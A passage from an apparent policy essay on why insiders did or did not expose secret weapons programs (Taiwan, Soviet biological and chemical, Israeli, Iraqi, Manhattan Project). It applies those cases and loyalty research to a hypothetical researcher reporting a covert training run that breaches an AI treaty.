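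It is less clear whether Russia had broken its commitments. A 1989 accord with the United States required both sides to list the chemical weapons they were developing, and Waller (2016), in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, considers Russia in breach of it. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who ran Russia's chemical disarmament, maintained that "we played the game under the agreed-upon rules", arguing that Russia had never renounced defensive research and had no stockpile of Novichok. The treaty banning chemical weapons opened for signature only in January 1993, after Mirzayanov had spoken out.

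### Conscience, and what came with it

Chang has given several reasons over the years. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that Chang believed the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's warning that China would use force if Taiwan acquired the bomb, and that he thought of people on both sides of the strait as Chinese. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he said he began to question the program after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and he called the CIA's efforts to assure him of his safety "the most important reason" he agreed to help.

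He was already an informant in 1984, two years before Chernobyl, so the disaster can't explain why he started, though it may have hardened his decision. His 1988 resignation letter gave five reasons, one of which was the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), then a new opposition party. When reporters asked about this almost three decades later, he said he was surprised at himself, because he had really been worried about ambitious politicians of any party (Taipei Times, 2017). None of this suggests that he was lying, but it makes a single motive hard to identify.

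Pasechnik's team had produced a plague microbe that could survive being sprayed into the air. The online biography *Vladimir Pasechnik* reports that he told the British officers who questioned him, "I couldn't sleep at night, thinking about what we were doing." The remark is second-hand, and little else is public about his motives.

Vanunu had become politically active as a student and opposed Israel's invasion of Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whatever happened to Israeli 'atomic spy' Vanunu?* Years after his release from prison, he said on Israeli television that he had acted "for the citizens of the world – including Israel", according to The Forward's *Israeli Nuclear Whistleblower Says He Does Not Regret His Actions*. Accounts of how he left Dimona differ. The Monitor reports that he returned to work there in 1986, took photographs and resigned. Amnesty International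 UK's *Israel/Occupied Territories* says his job ended in 1985, and other accounts say the plant laid him off, which, if true, may also have given him a grievance.

Mirzayanov comes closest to the researcher with the training log, because his complaint was partly about his government's broken promises. Waller writes that he objected both to the danger to the public and to the violation of Russia's current and upcoming commitments. In *What A Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok*, Englund (2018), the reporter he approached, remembers him as increasingly angry about the secret work. Mirzayanov and his co-author, the scientist and activist Lev Fyodorov, also reasoned that Russia and the United States were now friends and nobody should need nerve agents, so the race argument had lost much of its force for them. By contrast, an insider under an AI treaty would probably still have a rival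 to worry about.

Kamel showed the least sign of conscience. From Jordan, he called for Saddam's overthrow and complained of Iraq's isolation. But he had been losing a struggle for influence with Saddam's son Uday, seems to have feared for his life, and apparently hoped to lead Iraq himself. He had also helped organise the concealment he then described to inspectors. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. His case suggests that inspectors can get valuable evidence from someone with mostly selfish motives, if they can check what he says.

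### Why they acted when they did

For most of these people, the good that exposure would do ($B$) and the relief of conscience ($C$) in the inequality $pB + R + C > L + qP$ were probably large well before they acted. The events just before their disclosures mostly changed the terms on the right side, $L$ and $qP$.

Chang joined the program in 1967. Around 1970, while training in Tennessee, he turned down a lunch invitation from a man who, he learned years later, worked for the CIA. He said he wasn't interested because he had an assignment to complete. When the agency approached him again in 1980, he agreed to talk. By then Deng had issued his warning, which raised $B$, but the promises to protect Chang and his family also lowered his expected penalty, $P$.

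Pasechnik began planning to defect in 1988, but the Soviet authorities had never allowed him to travel abroad. In 1989 they sent him to France, where he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. His objection to the work may not have changed that year, but until he left the country, he would have been reporting the program to people who could arrest him.

Mirzayanov had less to lose by speaking out after he was fired. He had first tried to change things through his institute's usual channels and got nowhere. In 1991 he published a short article in the newspaper *Kuranty* that hinted at the program, but only his employer and the KGB noticed, according to Outskirts Press' *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*. The institute fired him, so he had no job to lose when he made his much fuller disclosure in September 1992, and $L$ was smaller. A government that dismisses a doubter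 from a covert AI program could likewise remove one of her reasons to keep quiet.

His colleague Vladimir Uglev, a leading designer of the new agents, came forward in early 1993, after Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The new treaty may have given him a stronger argument. But he also sat on the local council and relied on the immunity from prosecution that came with his seat. Respect for the treaty and ordinary caution probably both influenced his timing.

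### Whom they told

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites, but Chang informed the CIA instead, after it approached him. Unlike the IAEA, the CIA could offer him a fake passport, a flight, a safe house in Virginia and eventually a new life in Idaho, where he worked at a US government laboratory.

The United States could also act on what Chang told it, because it supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and much of its defence. Within about a month it had pressed Taiwan into ending the program. David Albright, who wrote a history of the program, told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny. An insider who doubts that anyone will act may do better to tell a powerful ally of the accused state than an inspectorate that needs permission to visit.

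But specific evidence also makes its source easier to find. US officials got Chang out partly because his information was precise enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him, according to an article held by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. In the inequality, the same details raised both $p$, the chance that someone would believe him and act, and $q$, the chance that he would be identified.

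Pasechnik had no inspectorate to approach, because the Biological Weapons Convention didn't create one. Britain kept his defection quiet, and the public learned his name only in 1994. British and American leaders pressed Moscow in private, but the Soviet government kept denying the program. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) reports that Russia acknowledged it only after Boris Yeltsin became president.

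Vanunu chose the press, and a delay in publication gave Israel time to capture him. While the *Sunday Times* spent weeks checking his claims, he grew frustrated and approached the rival *Sunday Mirror*. Amnesty International UK mentions an allegation that the *Mirror*'s owner then tipped off Israeli intelligence. An Israeli agent lured Vanunu to Rome on 30 September 1986, where her colleagues drugged and kidnapped him, five days before the *Sunday Times* published. He served 17½ years, much of it in solitary confinement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Held 17 Years for Treason Is Free, Defiant*. An inspectorate would also need time to check an insider's report, and the insider would be in danger during that time.

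Mirzayanov and Fyodorov told Englund that publishing in Western newspapers as well as in Moscow might protect them, because Russia depended on American aid. The publicity didn't prevent Mirzayanov's arrest that October. He spent 11 days in Lefortovo, the old KGB prison, and then lived under house arrest while the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made his revelations a crime. But the United States and Germany took up his case, and the prosecution collapsed in 1994.

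Of the five, only Kamel is known to have given his evidence to international inspectors. His departure prompted Iraq's government, apparently afraid of what he would reveal, to lead the inspectors to a farm with hundreds of thousands of pages of hidden weapons documents and blame him for hiding them. The inspectors interviewed him in Jordan two days later. He told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but most people did not believe this until after the 2003 invasion.

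Chang and Pasechnik relied on foreign intelligence services to escape, and Kamel relied on Jordan's king. No inspectorate got any of these people out of their country. The draft AI treaty would have member states offer asylum, so the researcher with the log would also have to depend on another government, quite possibly the rival's.

### Chang's claim to have served his country

Chang rejects the word betrayal. He told Cheung that he had informed for the CIA because he thought it was "good for the people of Taiwan". He believed that a Taiwanese bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely, and that certain generals and politicians might have used it to try to retake the mainland. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a history from the Institute for Science and International Security, calls him an "informant and patriot" and urges Taiwan's government to recognise his heroism.

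Chang also argues, more narrowly, that he betrayed at most one man, Hau Pei-tsun, the general who later became defence minister. He says President Chiang Ching-kuo's policy was to keep the ability to make nuclear weapons without actually making them, and that the defence establishment was going further. There is some support for this in Hau's 1985 order that the nuclear institute become able to produce weapons within three to six months. But an order to get ready could still fit Chiang's policy, and it came a year after Chang had become an informant.

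His critics have two replies. The first is that he got the consequences wrong. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies in Taiwan, told Cheung that the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. John Tkacik, a retired American diplomat, argued in the Taipei Times (2021) that Taiwan now faces China without a deterrent, and quoted a passage in which Chang himself says that a leader needs a bargaining chip that can intimidate foreign powers. Albright, however, thinks the bomb would have raised the risk of a Chinese attack and might have led the United States to stop supporting Taiwan.

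The other reply applies regardless of the consequences. Chang Jung-feng, a former national security adviser, told the Taipei Times (2017) that such decisions were not a colonel's to make. Even Lo Chih-cheng, a DPP legislator who had written a foreword to Chang Hsien-yi's book, said that from a Taiwanese point of view he "has indeed been a traitor". This objection seems harder to answer, because an insider who is right about the danger still has no authority to settle her country's defence policy. But when Chang Hsien-yi began informing, Taiwan was under martial law and the program was secret, so ordinary Taiwanese had no say in it either.

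An insider who exposed a breach of an AI treaty would have an answer to being called a traitor that Chang only partly had. Her government would have publicly promised not to do what it was doing, so she could say that she was holding it to its own decision. Her critics might well call her a traitor anyway. The physicist Wu Ta-you raised his objections only inside the government. As science adviser to Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, he argued against the defence ministry's plutonium plan in the 1960s and persuaded Chiang to drop it. Even so, some in the military later called him a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

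Others also claimed to be serving their country. Vladimir Petrenko, a former Russian army officer, fell ill after volunteering in 1982 to test a protective suit, and came to believe that the army had exposed him to a new chemical weapon. At a conference in Moscow in 1993, he told security officials to stop persecuting people "who are trying to help Russia and us to survive". Vanunu appealed to the world as well as to Israel, and answered the charge of treason by saying he was "proud and happy" to have done what he did, as RFE/RL (2004) reported. Kamel's claim to be rescuing Iraq is the least convincing, because he stood to gain so much from Saddam's fall.

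These arguments mostly come from interviews and speeches given after the disclosures, so they are better evidence of how people defended what they did than of why they did it.

### The colleagues who stayed silent

The Soviet biological weapons program employed about 65,000 people by one estimate. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts the Biopreparat network alone at several thousand scientists and technicians. Yet the West got its first inside account only in 1989, from Pasechnik, some fifteen years after the Soviet Union set up the network. The next major source was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, who had long believed that the United States had a similar program. He writes in *Biohazard* that he left in 1992, after 17 years inside, when the Soviet Union had already collapsed.

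The share of people who spoke depends heavily on how many staff knew what the program was for. If all 65,000 knew, the two disclosures represent about 0.003% of them. If only 5,000 knew, the share is 0.04%. Under the formula for independent reporters, a project of 500 people would have a 1.5% chance of exposure at the lower rate and an 18% chance at the higher rate. For eight people, the chance would be well under 1% at either rate.

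Neither percentage is a good estimate of $s$, the chance that someone who knows of a violation reports it. Many employees may have believed the civilian cover story or understood only their own task. Others may have wanted to speak but had no safe way to do it. Pasechnik, for example, would have looked like a loyal director until his trip to France. Some informants may also never have been named. Albright's history concludes that someone other than Chang was probably spying on Taiwan's program for the United States in the 1970s.

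Studying only the people who spoke makes conscience look far more decisive than it was. Suppose 5,000 people understood the Soviet program, 1,000 of them lay awake over it as Pasechnik did, and the only two who spoke were among those 1,000. A researcher who interviewed those two would find that both had been deeply troubled, and might conclude that a troubled conscience leads people to speak, even though 998 of the 1,000 troubled people said nothing. These numbers are invented, as no real figures exist for the staff who stayed silent.

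The dates also matter, because a survey of weapons scientists in 1979 would have counted Chang, Pasechnik, Mirzayanov and Alibek among the silent majority. Mirzayanov spent 26 years at his institute, and his later explanation was "I just did my job", according to SBS's *Novichok scientist's 'deep regret' over his role*.

The Russian chemical program shows more clearly how that silence worked. In 1987 a Novichok leak poisoned Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist at Mirzayanov's institute. According to Waller, Zheleznyakov avoided the medical unit at first because staff saw reporting an accident as close to treason against one's boss. His colleagues took him to hospital, where the KGB told the doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage and made them sign a secrecy pledge. He could retire on a disability pension as long as he kept quiet, and he stayed silent for five years.

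He spoke in late 1992, after Mirzayanov and Fyodorov did. Within a month of their first visit, Englund had found other scientists from the institute willing to talk to him, and Uglev and Petrenko publicly backed Mirzayanov the following year. Their decisions to report clearly weren't independent. Some of the silent staff seem to have been waiting for someone else to go first, and a small covert program with no contact between teams would make it much harder to follow someone else's example.

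The one attempt to find out what colleagues thought came three days after Petrenko's speech in 1993. Leaders of his former laboratory gathered its scientists and urged them to ask the city council to lift his immunity, so that prosecutors could try him for revealing state secrets. His accusers said the vote against him was unanimous, while his supporters said that 800 of the 1,100 voters had taken his side.

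## How does loyalty to a nation change what people report?

The colleagues who wanted Petrenko prosecuted and the voters who took his side could all have called themselves loyal Russians. Results from experiments on loyalty are also mixed. People who have just written about the value of loyalty are less willing to report someone close to them. But people who feel loyal to a group are often more honest than others, until someone reminds them of a rival. Loyalty therefore probably discourages reporting in a covert AI program that managers justify by pointing to a rival. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online workers playing games for small sums, so it is only a distant analogy for exposing a state secret.

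### Fairness against loyalty

Fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while loyalty means favouring one's own group. Reporting a colleague usually serves fairness at the expense of loyalty. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) ran five online studies, with 83 to 157 participants each, to test whether the balance between the two affects reporting.

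In one study, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report each kind of offender for each of seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to stabbing a shop owner to death.

| Offender | Willingness to report after the fairness essay | After the loyalty essay |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 |
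| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 |
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 |

Overall, the fairness group was more willing to report ($d = 0.47$). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the fairness group would be more willing about 63% of the time. A repeat with 151 people found a smaller difference ($d = 0.36$). Neither experiment had a neutral essay, so the difference could come from the fairness essay encouraging reporting, the loyalty essay discouraging it, or both.

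The gap was largest for friends and relatives, and for strangers it was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that loyalty would weigh on the researcher mostly when she thinks of her manager and team, since nearly all her fellow citizens are strangers to her.

But another of the studies found an effect on reporting a stranger. In it, 157 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, wrote about why either fairness or loyalty matters among fellow workers. They then saw a sloppy typing job, supposedly by the previous worker, and could say that this person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. Those who had written about loyalty were less willing to do so ($d = 0.37$). Loyalty to a large group of strangers, such as a nation, may therefore discourage people from reporting its members.

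The evidence is inconsistent on whether loyalty stops mattering once an offence is grave enough. An inspectorate would benefit if it did. In the first essay experiment, the two groups were almost equally willing to report the stabbing (6.48 and 6.33). In the repeat, the gap between the groups was 0.36 points, nearly as large as the gap for embezzlement.

People also seem to misjudge how much loyalty matters. Chicago Booth Review describes a follow-up to the federal employee research in which 150 people from many professions were bad at predicting how strongly loyalty and concern for others were linked to reporting. They greatly overestimated how much features of the organisation mattered. An engineer who kept quiet out of loyalty to her team might sincerely blame the lack of a good reporting channel.

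In a newspaper article about their studies, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. They suggested that people who value loyalty might respond better if reporting were described as a "larger loyalty" to the greater good.

### Loyal to whom?

The researcher could be loyal to her team, her laboratory, her country, or everyone whom ASI might harm. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties like these, and between loyalty and fairness. They find that the choice depends on how abstractly a person thinks about the situation. They also suggest that reminding employees of the broader groups they belong to may make reporting easier.

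A nation includes more people than a team but fewer than humanity, so appealing to national loyalty could encourage or discourage reporting. It might persuade an engineer to tell the ministry about an accident her team is covering up, or to help the ministry hide a training run from the inspectorate.

Loyal members may even report wrongdoing for their group's sake. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in *Blind loyalty?*, asked 89 members of American student fraternities how likely they would be to report hazing, the abuse of new members as an initiation. Members who were more loyal said they were more likely to report it, as did students who felt more loyal to their study groups in a business school class.

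This is weak evidence. Loyalty accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the fraternity members' answers and 6% in the students' answers. The loyalty questionnaire also asked whether members expected each other to deal with unethical behaviour, so some of the link between loyalty and their answers comes from the questionnaire itself. The business students read about hazing at a fraternity, which had nothing to do with their study groups.

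### What a rival changes

The main experiments by Hildreth and colleagues measured cheating. Some groups of three students discussed loyalty and signed a pledge to their group, while others discussed globalisation. Each student then had five minutes to find pairs of numbers adding up to ten in 20 grids. They scored their own work, and every correct answer earned money for the whole group. The students put their worksheets in a recycling bin, but hidden codes let the experimenters compare the claimed scores with the real ones.

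In the first experiment, 20% of those who had pledged loyalty overstated their scores, compared with 44% of the others. Three more laboratory experiments had similar results.

Three further experiments added competition. In one, 120 fraternity members received a message from their house president, who asked them to take the task seriously and wished them luck. Some were also told that the house was in a tough competition with two other houses for a big bonus, and that the president knew they could win. The other two experiments were similar but used online groups, who had pledged loyalty or chatted about the weather. The table shows the share who cheated. The last row, calculated from the counts, combines all three experiments.

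| Experiment | Loyal, rivals not mentioned | Loyal, rivals mentioned | Others, rivals not mentioned | Others, rivals mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternities | 23% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Online, first | 31% | 51% | 65% | 60% |
| Online, second | 40% | 60% | 66% | 56% |
| All three | 33% | 58% | 63% | 54% |

Hildreth and colleagues summarise this as loyal people cheating more when competition is high. Loyal people who heard about rivals did cheat more than loyal people who got the plain message, but not clearly more than less loyal people who heard about the same rivals. A more accurate summary would be that mentioning a rival removed the extra honesty that came with loyalty.

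The fraternities already knew that other houses were taking part, and the prizes were the same whichever message a member received. The messages differed in whether the leader stressed the competition. The researcher's manager did something similar when she asked about the logs and he told her that the rival was cheating too.

Hildreth and colleagues suggest that loyalty means acting in the group's interest, but people often don't know what that requires, so they fall back on the idea that a loyal person is also a decent one. When the group is competing, they take its interest to be winning. In a covert program, loyalty could in principle mean honouring the treaty that one's country signed, but in a race it comes to mean helping the country win. If this is right, credible evidence that the rival is complying might make loyal staff more honest, since it would remove the reason to put winning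 first. Nobody has tested this in a setting like a treaty.

Cheating is also different from staying silent. The competition experiments didn't include the question about reporting, so they don't show whether a rival makes loyal people less willing to report. Hildreth and colleagues also say they don't know whether their results would hold for stronger loyalties, such as those in families or the military.

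There are also questions about the data and the method. In June 2023 Harvard placed one of the three authors, Francesca Gino, on leave and asked journals to retract four of her papers over concerns about data tampering, according to *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues. She has denied wrongdoing, and *Blind loyalty?* was not one of the four. Her two co-authors on *Blind loyalty?* told Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for her papers, that she collected none of the data for this one. The site's organisers haven't vetted these answers, and one of them, Max Bazerman, is also one of the two co-authors.

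The number task became well known through a 2008 study in which people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In a 2018 report, 19 laboratories repeated the study and found no such effect. Their result casts some doubt on the idea that loyalty keeps people honest by reminding them of ethics, but they didn't test what happens when a rival appears.

### How a manager can make it feel acceptable

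The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that most people behave decently to avoid reproaching themselves, and that they can switch off this self-reproach without giving up their moral standards. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways people do it. A manager in a covert AI program could encourage each of them with an ordinary remark.

| Mechanism | How it works | What the manager might say |
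|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act serves a higher purpose | "We're keeping this country safe." |
| Softened language | A bland name hides what the act is | "It's an extended calibration job." |
| Favourable comparison | Something worse makes the act look minor | "Three times the cap is nothing next to what they're running." |
| Displaced responsibility | An authority made the decision | "The ministry approved it, so it isn't your call." |
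| Diffused responsibility | Each person did only a small part | "All you did was restart a stalled job." |
| Minimised harm | Nobody seems to get hurt | "It's a model on a server. Who has it harmed?" |
| Dehumanisation | The people at risk count for less | "Those people wouldn't think twice about us." |
| Blaming the other side | The victims brought it on themselves | "They broke the treaty first." |

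These remarks affect different steps towards reporting. Softened language and favourable comparison make it harder to recognise the training run as wrongdoing. Displaced and diffused responsibility make it easier for the researcher to feel that reporting is somebody else's job. Minimised harm reduces $B$, the good she expects exposure to do. All eight reduce $C$, because someone who feels no guilt has none to relieve. Mirzayanov's explanation that he had just done his job is a real example of displaced responsibility.

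A 2005 study by Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo examined moral disengagement among government employees at prisons in three southern US states, some of whom carried out executions on official orders. Members of the execution teams justified the death penalty and disclaimed personal responsibility more strongly than guards who took no part. Staff who comforted the families rejected such reasoning. The study can't show whether these beliefs made the work possible or whether people adopted them afterwards to live with it.

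Some of the manager's remarks might also be true. The ministry may have approved the run, and the rival may be running something larger. Bandura's list describes how people excuse themselves, but it can't be used to tell an excuse from a good reason. The researcher could ask whether she would accept the same remark from an engineer on the rival's program. "They broke the treaty first" would fail that test if both sides said it about each other.

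### Blind and constructive patriotism

Schatz, Staub and Lavine (1999), in *On the varieties of national attachment*, surveyed two groups of American undergraduates and distinguished blind patriotism from constructive patriotism. Blind patriots judge their country favourably without question and don't tolerate criticism of it, while constructive patriots support questioning and criticising what it does in order to improve it. A more recent questionnaire, described in PsyPost's *New study demonstrates the problem with uncritical patriotism*, measures something close to blind patriotism with the statement "It is disloyal to criticize your own country".

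In the 1999 surveys, blind patriots tended to see more foreign threats and to choose information favourable to the United States. Constructive patriots tended to be more interested in politics, better informed about it and more active in it. A blind patriot in a covert program would probably accept the manager's claim about the rival without looking for evidence against it. A constructive patriot would be more likely to check the claim, and could see exposing the program as a service to her country, as Petrenko and Chang did.

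But neither survey asked about reporting, let alone reporting to foreigners. A constructive patriot might vote, protest or write to a legislator but think it wrong to give a training log to an international body. The researcher could also score fairly high on both kinds of patriotism, since each is a matter of degree.

Two experimental studies suggest how national loyalty might keep someone quiet even when she can see the harm. Bernhard Leidner and Emanuele Castano reported in 2012 that Americans who read about abuses by American soldiers thought more readily of loyalty and authority, and less readily of harm and fairness, than those who read about abuses by another country's soldiers. In 2013 Jonathan Baron, Ilana Ritov and Joshua Greene reported that some people felt a duty to vote for a policy that favoured their own nation even when they thought another policy was better overall.

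If the researcher feels a duty like that, she could believe that exposure would do a lot of good and still think it wrong to speak. $C$ represents relief in the inequality, but for her it could be negative, because she would expect to feel guilty for betraying her country. Telling her more about the dangers of ASI would raise $B$ without removing that guilt.

### The penalty for telling outsiders

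People also judge criticism by who makes it and who hears it. Since the early 2000s, the Australian psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues have shown that people take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. In early experiments, Australians read unflattering remarks about Australians and learned that the speaker was either Australian or foreign. The same remarks annoyed them more when the speaker was foreign.

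Hornsey argues that people respond to the critic's apparent motive. They assume that a fellow member cares about the group and wants to improve it, but they suspect an outsider of hostility. Knowing the group well didn't help critics much, since foreigners who had lived in Australia fared about as badly as those who hadn't. An inspectorate's technical expertise may therefore do little to make its accusations acceptable in the accused country.

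Members can lose their advantage by criticising the group to outsiders. In experiments published in 2005, Hornsey and colleagues found that people tended to react worse when a member did this than when the member said the same thing to other members. Speaking to outsiders can damage the group's reputation or help its opponents, so it makes people doubt the critic's good intentions.

Conflict seems to have a similar effect. Amarina Ariyanto, Hornsey and Cindy Gallois reported in 2010 that Indonesian Muslims normally preferred criticism of Muslims from a fellow Muslim to the same criticism from a Christian. After they read about conflict between the two religions, that preference disappeared. If this carries over to nations, her compatriots would treat the researcher most like an enemy when they felt most threatened by the rival country.

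Her colleagues might judge her more harshly than the public does. In a review of whistleblowing research, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in questionable behaviour often denigrate those who speak out against it. Everyone on the covert program has taken part in the violation, and many of her friends may work there, so their disapproval adds to the losses in $L$.

These experiments measured how people react to remarks they read, and the critics gave away no secrets. People would probably react more strongly to someone who handed a training log to an inspectorate, particularly if the rival government also saw the log. Her countrymen might be more forgiving if they regarded the inspectorate as partly their own, since their government helped create it.

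A treaty could encourage that view by letting insiders speak to an inspector from their own country, which might also feel less like betrayal to the researcher. But her government would find it easier to pressure that inspector, or the inspector's family, to reveal who had reported, which could raise $q$, the chance that her government identifies her.

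## Why did weapons scientists accept that a rival would build it anyway?

Even if the researcher could speak to an inspector from her own country, she would still face her manager's claim that the rival is cheating too. Scientists on secret weapons programs in the United States and the Soviet Union heard similar claims. Nearly all of them kept working, usually with no way to check the claims, and some carried on after the rival had dropped out.

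### The argument and its premises

The race argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival is building the technology.
2. It will keep building whether or not we hold back.
3. A world where only the rival has it is worse than one where both sides share the danger.
4. So building it ourselves is defensive.

People who accept that a rival is building the technology often treat the rest of the argument as obvious, but its other premises can still be false. The rival may be building it only because it thinks we are, and might stop if it could see that we had stopped. And if the technology is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, building our own would not protect anyone.

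Individuals can make a similar argument about their own jobs, that if they don't do the work, someone else will. This is a fairly good reason to think resigning would change little. But it doesn't count against reporting, because the engineer who replaced the researcher would probably fix the stalled jobs and never mention the log to anyone.

### Fear of a German bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had worried about this since early 1939. In a 1989 interview (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he described months of "mental torture" over whether to work on a bomb. He asked his old professor in Poland, who said that he wouldn't do it himself, but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Days later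 Germany invaded Poland, and Rotblat decided to work on the bomb. He told himself that a British bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

Rotblat joined the Los Alamos laboratory in January 1944. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. In October James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that, according to intelligence, the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

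Rotblat also had information that most of his colleagues lacked. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, doubted the October date because the Allied mission searching for German nuclear research found direct evidence only later, and Los Alamos heard of it later still. Rotblat insisted on the date and said that Chadwick often gave him intelligence before others had it. Ignorance might therefore explain why other scientists stayed that winter, but not why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

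Rotblat gave other explanations in a 1985 article, part of which the museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later about people who had made the opposite choice, so this may be unfair to some of them. But Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, said much the same about himself, telling the BBC that he had joined because of Germany and never reconsidered when it was defeated.

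The race argument had brought people into the project, but by 1945 they had these other reasons to stay and finish it, none of which depended on a German bomb. An engineer could likewise join a covert AI program because of a rival and later stay for other reasons, so proof that the rival was complying might come too late to change her decision.

The authorities also made sure nobody learned from Rotblat's example. When he asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dates in it were impossible, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But he still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing that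 he was leaving because he thought the project had lost its purpose.

### The petition and the poll

In the summer of 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory did object to how the government would use the bomb. In June a committee led by the physicist James Franck warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts. The committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on controls.

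In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1945) then argued to President Truman that fear of an atomic attack on America had justified the work, and that Germany's defeat had removed that fear. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. Groves had the petition classified and kept it from the president, according to WGBH, a Boston broadcaster. Government files also hold lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks officials used these lists to retaliate, though he infers this from the lists themselves.

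According to Ptak (2008), Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled about 250 of its scientists that same month at the request of his superior, Arthur Compton, and 150 replied. The counts come from Daniels's memo to Compton, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would make Japan surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
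| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 87% of those polled chose an option that allowed eventual full military use, but 85% preferred an alternative to immediate full use. The most popular option was ambiguous because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base. Neither the poll nor the petition addressed whether the scientists should have stopped working when Germany was defeated. The petition's 70 signers had noticed that the original reason for the work was gone, but they still didn't propose abandoning the bomb.

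### Parity and deterrence

Cold War scientists had a real rival. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, later the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, began work on its hydrogen bomb in 1948. In his memoirs he recalled thinking the work was essential, and he came to justify it by strategic parity, the idea that neither superpower would attack if both were about equally strong. He also thought that if the United States had not built a hydrogen bomb, Stalin would have seen this as a trick or a weakness and continued the Soviet program. If so, American scientists who said that restraint wouldn't stop the Soviets were right.

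But parity can also be a reason to stop. Someone who wants only to keep level with a rival can accept a treaty that limits both sides much more easily than someone who wants to win. In 1967 Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences, because he thought such defences would upset the balance. The following year his essay calling for cooperation with the West appeared abroad, and the authorities barred him from secret work.

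The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory in California in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Their politics varied, and quite a few were liberals, but they largely shared a belief that nuclear weapons existed to prevent war, so designing them was ethical. In Gusterson's account, newcomers absorbed this belief as they got their clearances, learned to keep secrets from their families and took part in nuclear tests. They didn't need fresh evidence about what the Soviets were building, because deterrence had become part of how they saw their profession.

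Both men's evidence is about programs whose existence broke no treaty. The staff of a covert AI program would also have to accept the claim that the other side had already broken the agreement.

### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest match, because the ban on such weapons was already in force. Ken Alibek was a newly qualified military doctor when he arrived at a secret plant near Omutninsk, in western Russia, in 1975. In a private interview, a KGB officer told him that the Soviet Union had signed an international treaty banning biological weapons, and that the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Alibek replied that he believed this too. The interview took five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised the ethics of the work with him again.

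Before he had thought to ask, the KGB gave him the same answer the researcher's manager gave, that a rival would build it anyway. This was plausible, since the United States had run a large biological weapons program until President Nixon renounced it in 1969. Soviet specialists assumed that Nixon was only hiding it better. An army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old weapons centre, still studied dangerous diseases for defence, and some former weapons scientists worked there. Press reports and congressional hearings showed that prominent Americans had suspicions too.

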